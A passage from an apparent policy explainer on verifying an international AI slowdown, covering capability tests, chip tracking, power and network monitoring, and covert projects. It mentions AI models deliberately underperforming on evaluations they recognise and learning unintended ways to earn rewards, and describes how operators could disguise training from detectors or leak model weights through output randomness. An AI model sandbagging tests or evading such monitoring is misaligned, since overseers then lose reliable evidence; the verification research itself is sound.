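The third objection concerns what companies would do after reaching the limit. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into RL, which could be the more dangerous kind of training. RL rewards results, and a model can learn to get them in ways nobody intended. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train. Stein-Perlman shares this concern and would rather cap the compute companies use. He expects the pause would end suddenly if a rival stole the accumulated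 methods.

Kaplan's examples are a decisive objection to a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which allows for other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as a research tool, but he wants developers to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Capability tests

Capability tests come closer than compute to measuring what the drafters care about. They detect gains from data, algorithms and reinforcement learning, and an outside evaluator with access to the model can run them. Heim and Koessler agree that capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute, but consider them much harder to measure. Developers also get the test results only after training.

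Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. Scores then levelled off near 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A limit set as an MMLU score would no longer distinguish between frontier models.

Indexes like Epoch's avoid this problem by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that new tests can join the scale as old ones stop distinguishing between models. The results still depend on which tests are included. Anthropic's version uses hundreds, mostly private, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's testing showed capabilities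 growing faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch's showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Two governments using different tests could likewise disagree about whether someone had broken a treaty.

A developer near a treaty limit would also have an incentive for its model to do badly on the test. The model itself might deliberately underperform if it recognised the test, and Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when they are being evaluated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators are already struggling to keep up with models' progress in the skills used in AI research.

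Inspectors would also have to test models that companies have not released. The curves Kaplan published include three such models, and the one from November scored well above Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### The share of AI research done by AI

Many supporters of pacing fear recursive self-improvement, so they want to limit it directly. IFP suggests that governments identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power into safety research or products for customers.

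Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power between uses. These measurements could warn of an acceleration before it appears in a finished model.

The first of these is hard to turn into a treaty limit because the share of tasks AI does doesn't determine how fast research goes. Suppose AI takes over 90% of research tasks and does them instantly, but the remaining 10% used to take up half of the researchers' time. Research would then go only twice as fast. If the remaining tasks had taken a hundredth of the time, research could go a hundred times as fast, and the reported share would still be 90%.

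The evidence on automation is also mixed. IFP cites an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers given similar time. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a new test. Even a clear acceleration in AI progress may have a cause other than automation. According to the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced RL for reasoning, and Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's scores sped up because the same technique reached it later, whereas many people credit AI agents helping with the research.

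Companies hold almost all the evidence on who does the research. Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations check its figures, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Under a treaty, the American and Chinese governments would each need to trust figures like these from the other country's companies.

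## How could inspectors check what declared data centres are doing?

Inspectors need to know how many chips a declared data centre holds and what those chips are computing. They could start counting chips almost at once. Some methods for checking computation have so far worked only in small tests, and others exist only as designs.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. This is practical because production is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC makes nearly all the processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds a processor data fast enough to keep it busy. That memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Other governments could spot a new factory for advanced processors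 by following ASML's deliveries of lithography machines.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a simple directory that lists the owner of each chip by its unique identification number. If chips went missing on the way from the factory, whoever held them last would be responsible. Owners would report resales and losses, and inspectors would check entries at random. Shavit sees the directory as an extension of the tracking that already supports American export controls. The directory would require honest records but no special electronics.

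The supply chain is becoming less concentrated, though. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that only 20% to 30% of the output has been usable. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its Chinese rival Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. An agreement signed soon could rely mostly on inspectors at a few companies outside China, but a later one would also need inspectors inside Chinese factories.

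Tracking from the factory would cover only new chips, so governments would still have to declare the older ones.

### Inspectors and cameras

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as deployable now. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines visits to nuclear sites with records of nuclear material, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. Inspectors at a data centre could compare the chips' serial numbers with the directory and confirm that chips meant to be off are off.

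Inspection visits take a lot of labour, and tamper-proof cameras could help to monitor a site between them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also considers video walkthroughs, in which a remote auditor directs someone through the building to show where the chips are. It describes the method as relatively established but relatively invasive.

None of this reveals much about the computation. Shavit points out that permitted and forbidden training runs use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking at the machines.

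Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that more physical access can often substitute for them. Koopmanschap and Barten add a last resort for when inspectors cannot tell what a facility is doing. The operator switches it off with a single cut to the power, and inspectors check that it stays off. An agreement could therefore begin before the better methods are ready, if governments would accept that much access despite their fear of spying. But switching off facilities for lack of a better check would also prevent their chips from being used for medicine or business.

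### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's 2023 paper is the origin of much of the later work on checking computation. Its title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The scheme has six steps:

1. Governments set up the chip directory, so that inspectors know who owns each chip.
2. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) pauses the chip and saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. It also computes a *hash* of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if the weights were different. The chip stores the hash and the owner keeps the copy.
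3. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. The inspectors get only hashes of it, so they learn no secrets but can tell if the developer changes it later.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
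5. For every hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that explains the weights. The two sides re-run a few short stretches on computers that both of them trust, starting from one checkpoint and seeing whether they arrive close to the next.
6. If the transcript holds up, they use it to check the rules. It shows how much compute the run used and what data went into it, and they can test the resulting model.

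An operator would have to hide a forbidden run on every chip that took part, because inspectors need only one incriminating chip in their sample to expose it. Refusing to cooperate counts against the operator, as in a financial audit.

The number of chips to inspect follows from a short formula. If *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, and *p* is the probability with which inspectors want to catch it, they need to inspect

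n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. Shavit works through a run of about 10^25 FLOP, with 10 million AI chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100. To finish within a month, the run needs about 1,270 chips, or 0.013% of the total. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold a snapshot from that month, so *q* is about 0.012%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. One inspector might manage 1,000 a year, so the job would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

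The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on the threshold. By the same formula, catching a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would take about 2,300 inspectors. The number also grows with the world's stock of chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate at 20.2 million. The guarantee strictly covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because weights saved before a run crosses the threshold don't prove a violation.

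Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems to solve, some of them serious. Nobody had a proven way to rule out a forged transcript. Firmware could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lacked the necessary security features. Inspectors would also have to trust the chipmaker that writes the firmware, which would be hard for a rival government to accept. The operator would lose some time to the pauses, store checkpoints that may each be terabytes in size, and pay for the re-runs. Shavit gave no total cost but noted that operators would accept an extra 1% on their computing bill much more readily than 20%.

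### Re-running a sample of the work

Re-running a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would re-run a sample. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 segments of work and 10 of them are false. If inspectors re-run each segment with probability *s*, they miss all 10 with probability (1 − *s*)^10, so they catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^10. The table compares this with a job ten times as large with the same proportion of false segments.

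| Share of segments re-run | Chance of catching 10 false segments in 1,000 | Chance of catching 100 false segments in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For a given proportion of false work, the chance of detection depends on how many segments inspectors re-run. Larger jobs are therefore easier to check, because re-running the same share of the work means more re-runs. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. This is encouraging for frontier training, where 3,200 short segments could be a tiny part of the whole.

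These figures assume that the operator cannot predict which segments the inspectors will choose. To ensure this, *SciCheck* (2026), a recent version of the method, requires the operator to publish a hash that commits it to all the checkpoints from one stage of training. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments to check. The operator can then delete the other checkpoints, which saves a great deal of storage.

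The figures also depend on a re-run always exposing a false segment, which rounding makes less certain. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which chips add numbers slightly affects the result. Two honest runs can therefore differ a little, so inspectors have to accept near matches, and a dishonest operator might exploit that tolerance.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, largely removes this problem for inference. In experiments with standard software, outputs matched to the last bit as long as the hardware, software versions, model and number of requests processed together stayed the same. Most of these rarely change, and recording the number of requests takes one extra integer per step. The exceptions were a few routines, seldom used in modern systems, that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a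 program that reproduces the calculations of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors would not need the operator's hardware.

Some checks of this kind are possible today. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests inference by giving a trusted copy of the model the same request and random seed, then comparing the outputs. This requires no extra work from the company that runs the model, and the researchers tried it on companies that serve an open Llama model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies sampling to fine-tuning that customers pay another company to do. Training is still harder to reproduce than inference, so *SciCheck* measures only how far the re-run's final weights are from those the operator committed to.

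Re-running can show that the declared work really happened. It cannot show that the chips did nothing else in the time left over.

### Measuring power and chip activity

Physical measurements may reveal undeclared work. Training a model involves processing text and then calculating how each weight should change. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as only processing it. The operator cannot change the weights this way without using the extra energy.

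In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings contain nothing about the model or its data, and taking them once a second doesn't slow the chip down. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to distinguish training from other work, which it did correctly 98.2% of the time.

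Over five rounds, they disguised the training in new ways and improved the detector in response. The hardest disguises to detect came from an evader who had studied the detector's inner workings. The improved detector caught between 43% and 87% of unfamiliar disguises of this kind. It did better when several chips trained together, catching at least 99.6% of unfamiliar disguises. That result matters more for a treaty because developers train frontier models on many chips.

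False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the readings from chips that were not training. In a data centre with 100,000 chips and no training, that rate would produce about 3,000 wrong flags in every round of readings. Inspectors could use the detector to decide where to look, but a single flag would be weak evidence that a chip was training.

The readings also come from a chip that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would stop the operator from altering them, but this protection does not exist yet. Sensors outside the chip avoid the problem if inspectors own them and can keep the operator away from them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200. Their detector reached 97% accuracy on families of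 models that it had not been trained on. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that one kind of disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but a second test raised it to at least 98%.

Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work and had a detector flag anything different, rather than teaching it what training looks like, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector found all 188 episodes of hidden training that it was scored on, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

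This approach depends on a complete and honest record of the permitted work. If the record omits some of this work, the detector may sound the alarm almost constantly, but inspectors will at least know that something is wrong. If the record is corrupt, the detector can miss hidden training. Inspectors can test the detector with work they know to be training, though this exposes only some of the failures. Kimpson also used a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

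It is much harder to work out how much computation took place from a power meter. Suppose the declared work could use anything from 80 to 100 units of energy. If it used 80, hidden work could have used another 20 without making the total look suspicious. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) quantified this for Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than the declared kind. In an actual schedule run on the chips, at least 41% could stay hidden.

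The bound falls to 5.9% under the tightest conditions, in which inspectors can also re-run the declared work and observe how the chips are operating. This is a large improvement, but it may not be enough for a strict treaty. If the same bound held for 100,000 H100s, the unexplained share would equal 5,900 chips. At full speed, those chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two days and 10^25 in about twenty. They would need more than five years to reach 10^27, so the method is much better suited to the looser limits.

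A power meter on the whole building would be cheaper than a sensor on each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that looks for signs of training in such a meter's readings, but tests it only on simulated data.

### Watching the network

Hidden work is of little use if the results cannot leave the data centre, so Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world and computes hashes of all the traffic. The operator stores the traffic data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and have the operator reveal the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work without showing the data to the inspectors.

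The two governments would not have to trust any one processor in the device. Optical splitters, which only divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of what the other side's components send. This lets the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and lets the inspectors confirm that the hashes are genuine.

Nobody has built the device yet. Its designers expect the main cost of a demonstration version to be a few months' work by a small team of engineers, with the parts costing less. The design's main weakness for now is that an operator could hide information in the slight unpredictability of AI outputs. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy a large model out in under three days. Exact re-running of the kind Cankaya demonstrated could prevent much of this leakage. The design also assumes that the building has no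 other connection to the outside, which inspectors would have to confirm separately.

### Security features inside the chip

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. Some leading AI chips already offer *confidential computing*, which keeps data private while the chip works on it and lets an outsider verify which code the chip is running. Confidential computing and *secure boot*, which makes a chip start only with approved software, could together produce a trustworthy log of everything the chip does.

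A rival might not believe the log, because China would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust chips designed by Huawei. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, explains that inspectors cannot examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Shavit adds that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors in his scheme would also look for signs of tampering. New security features would take years and cost money, because manufacturers would have to design the chips and then replace much of the existing stock.

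### Six layers of verification

Each method has gaps, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using several at once. It describes six layers of verification aimed at operations that use thousands of chips for months, so that smaller projects could continue without inspection.

| Layer | What it could reveal | State of readiness | What it relies on |
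|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | what each chip has run | some features are common, but not secure enough against a state | a chip design and supplier that both sides trust |
| Network taps | data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | needs development | jointly vetted devices and a trusted cluster for analysis |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | computing that the declared work doesn't account for | needs development | secure sensors and a trusted cluster for re-runs |
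| Whistleblower programmes | violations that employees know about | ready | an insider willing to speak |
| Interviews with staff | inconsistent accounts | ready | accomplices who cannot lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | violations of any kind | in use | spies and intercepts, which other countries find hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. Using several lowers the chance of missing a violation. If three layers each missed 30% of violations and their failures were unrelated, only 2.7% of violations would escape all three. But the failures may be related, because network taps and sensors both send their data to a trusted cluster for analysis, and a flaw in the cluster could weaken both layers. The layers that rely on people do not share such a flaw with the technical ones, so they are more valuable than one would expect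 from their uncertain success rates.

Baker and colleagues base their conclusions on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They expect that operators could get round the technical layers until research and construction have progressed substantially. The tests of 2026 are a start on that research, but most used only one chip or a handful.

### A data centre that both sides have verified

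Almost every proposal includes a trusted cluster, which Harack and colleagues describe in the most detail. The two sides would build and guard a neutral data centre together and inspect all its hardware, but neither could read the data inside.

The operator's own data centre would produce *cryptographic commitments*, which are hashes of its code, data and settings. The operator would later send the originals to the neutral data centre, where checking them against the hashes would prove that nothing had changed. Inspectors could then run their own tests there and keep the tests secret from the operator, and only the results would leave the neutral data centre. The commitments could come from confidential computing on the chips or from devices on the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, since an attack on one would not automatically defeat the other.

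They expect preparation to take a few years, possibly as many as five, since they rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take only several months to design, build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take several years. They leave open how difficult and expensive it would be to install the network devices at scale, and want more research on how to keep the neutral data centre secure.

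Algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If their efficiency grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, reaching a given capability would take about 7,800 times less computation after five years. Harack and colleagues allow for this by assuming rapid algorithmic progress and training spread over many small data centres. Their plan could still work, but it would have to cover far more sites than a plan for today's largest data centres.

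Governments could start testing these checks before there is a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes trying them on exported chips, since the United States already wants to know where those chips are and who is using them. The tests would give inspectors practice and show which methods still work when an operator has a reason to cheat.

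## Could a secret project escape detection?

A small secret project could probably escape detection. Checks at declared data centres would not reveal undeclared chips, so governments would have to find those too. Published research suggests they could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided nobody had deliberately hidden them, but would often miss smaller ones. Research into better AI methods needs even fewer chips, so evidence of it may have to come from people who know about it.

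### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware capable of violating an agreement must be under control. Governments then have to prevent the misuse of monitored chips, prevent anyone from acquiring new chips that inspectors are not tracking, and find hidden existing chips. Better methods keep reducing the computation a violation requires, so they examine how small a violation can get before each of these tasks becomes unmanageable. They call that size the *enforcement breaking point*.

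Efforts to prevent misuse of monitored chips would not obviously fail at any particular threshold. Inspectors monitor each chip separately, so a lower threshold raises their costs but makes no single chip harder to check. Tracking new chips is nearly as robust while so few factories can make them. Diverting a hundred chips is easier than diverting ten thousand, but tracking does not suddenly fail at a particular number. If simpler chips became good enough for a violation, a country might manage to build a secret factory, but the factory would be larger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied, so the search for data centres would fail first.

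A hidden data centre gets harder to find as it shrinks. It draws less power and employs fewer people, and a greater number of ordinary buildings look like it.

If tracking worked perfectly, governments would need to search only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards. That is a strong assumption, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Experience with export controls gives some reason for doubt. American exporters already have to trace their chips to the final user, but C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, finds in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) that gaps in enforcement remain. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement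 documents and reports that China's armed forces are acquiring advanced American chips. Tracking could work better under a treaty, since both governments would be helping. The buyers also left public documents behind, which is mildly encouraging for detection.

### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most about a million frontier AI chips. They report that about 20.2 million such chips exist and that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million.

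The bound is too loose to be reassuring, because a million H100s running at full speed would reach 10^27 FLOP, the most permissive of the proposed limits, in about 12 days. But most of the untraced chips probably belong to owners who haven't appeared in public records, rather than to anyone deliberately hiding them, and a government could demand private records.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located the data centres housing only about 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it looked only for large sites. Its catalogue, *Data Centers*, relies on satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build such facilities. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together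 hold significant computing power.

The August 2026 essay *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* is much more optimistic. It proposes that governments require the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales records, then subtract the chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check. The subtraction makes sense, but small errors matter. With 20.2 million chips, a 1% error in the records would be about 200,000 chips, twice as many as are needed to finish a 10^27 FLOP run in four months. Inspectors who found a shortfall would know that chips were missing but not where to look.

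A commenter on the essay objected that classified sites would stay closed to inspectors. The reply was that refusing access would itself justify pressure, as it does when a state keeps IAEA inspectors out of a nuclear enrichment plant. This answer is reasonable for a site the other side already knows about.

If China began a competent effort one year before a deal like Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, according to comments on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). The comments give a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. This is higher than Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million partly because Plan A begins in 2029, when the world would have many more chips. The project says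 its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

A hoard of that size would matter more under a halt than under Plan A. During a halt it might be the only hardware in the world training a new frontier model, while under Plan A it would compete with a much larger and growing stock of legal chips.

### What satellites and power records can find

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's description of this equipment alongside the time each site would take to reach the strictest and loosest proposed limits if its chips ran at an H100's full speed.

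| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months | 320 years |

The largest of these sites would fit into about 2,000 square metres. Unlike the smaller sites, it stands out because its cooling equipment is too big for a building that size. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

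A single site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit that Scher and colleagues propose within two weeks, with a good chance of going unnoticed. The same site could not break Aguirre's limit in any useful amount of time. A looser limit is much easier to police, but that only helps if the models it permits are safe.

The figure of 10 megawatts comes largely from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In a test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. This is weak evidence for a precise boundary, because the four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10. A program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which would accumulate quickly in a search of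 a million buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that one open study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not to establish the smallest site that can be found. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that nobody has published.

Inspectors could also search electricity records for secret data centres, which draw steady power day and night. Most commercial buildings do not, though cryptocurrency mines and some factories do. The paper cites an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could plausibly visit them all. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and a load that small also resembles those of millions of ordinary businesses. Inspectors would need electricity companies' cooperation to get the records, but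 they could use satellites without anyone's permission.

All these estimates assume that the owner does not try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who did try could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A site that large could break even the loosest proposed limit. A suspicious government would want a firm answer on this part of their analysis more than any other, but they describe it as under-investigated.

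The size of a site may also become a less reliable sign of a secret project. Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which would let a project use several inconspicuous sites instead of one large one.

### Research needs far fewer chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data and algorithms. But the experiments that lead to better algorithms can be very small.

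*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research. It cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, and the *Tentative Draft* would require clusters to be declared only if they were at least twice as large.

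However, people in the industry report that many ideas that work well in small tests fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations have different benefits at different scales. A secret group would eventually want a lot of computing power to test its ideas, and the largest clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore keeps the earlier agreement's check for new methods in permitted training runs, which could stop a secret discovery from being used on those clusters. The check would not help if the group had a large enough cluster of its own.

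The paper lists 28 measures. Some are for finding covert projects, and others apply to known organisations, declared chips, or the spread of dangerous models and methods. At a company that used to do frontier research, for example, auditors could work on site full time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also read all the company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that all the code went through the system and that nobody could trick it.

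*An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to each AI company's messages, work logs, code and computing records. Inspectors would probably notice a forbidden project inside a known company, but this access would not directly reveal a laboratory whose existence they didn't suspect.

A ban would also discourage research by making it illegal. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, or tenfold in about 15 months. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same tenfold fall would take about 13 years with a tenth of the effort.

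The guess assumes that AI research needs people who can be frightened off. Today most AI research requires both human experts and chips, but once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need only the chips. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

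Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify a research ban. The paper calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge and says that some of the verification measures still need a lot of development. It also raises the risk that governments would misuse the measures for political repression. That risk is considerable for searches and monitoring of researchers' devices, but small for a telephone line for whistleblowers.

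### What insiders and spies could reveal

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find covert projects. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, accidental leaks and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. An insider can reveal the purpose of a building that looks ordinary from above, or report a forbidden experiment that runs on eight chips.

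The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* members, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 95% for 300 people and 18% for 20. A state would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower.

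Governments could make detection more likely by rewarding informants. Scher's model is a programme at the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Asylum seems more important than money here, because someone who reveals their own government's secret project to a rival may be charged with treason, while the law protects people who report companies to an American regulator.

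International inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as they can already interview staff at chemical facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Polygraphs might help inspectors decide whom to question further, but scientists have not shown that polygraph screening is reliable.

Intelligence agencies could look for researchers being hired, chips being rented and suspicious communications. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly allowed each side to use its own technical means of surveillance and forbade the other side from interfering with them. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

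AI may make human sources more valuable, according to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. It argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood the world with disinformation and noise, and may make electronic communications less secure. But it adds that counterintelligence services could also use AI to predict where foreign case officers will operate, which would make sources harder to recruit and meet.

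Tips can be wrong, and a rival may dismiss even a correct one as a fabrication, so inspectors need the right to check them on site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No country has ever requested one. The provision is a good legal precedent, but nobody knows whether a major power would open a secret site at a rival's request.

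Human informants may also be harder to find once AI systems can do most of the work, because a secret project that would have needed hundreds of researchers may then need only a few. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that covert projects are "much more worrying" if a deal begins when AI is already rapidly improving AI.

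## Why would rivals race if both prefer to stop?

Two governments can both prefer a joint slowdown and still race, because neither can be sure the other will slow down, and each fears that it may fall behind if it slows down alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that fear is enough to cause a race and what might remove it.

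### One choice, three games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the United States and China as two countries racing to develop AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace, which leaves time for safety work, or an accelerated pace, at which it neglects that work. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*, where a *payoff* is a number for how much a country values an outcome. At equal pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger of a catastrophe.

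Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. If both countries hold back, each expects half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. If one country races alone, it expects 8 minus *c* and its rival expects 4 minus *c*. When *c* is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff listed first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

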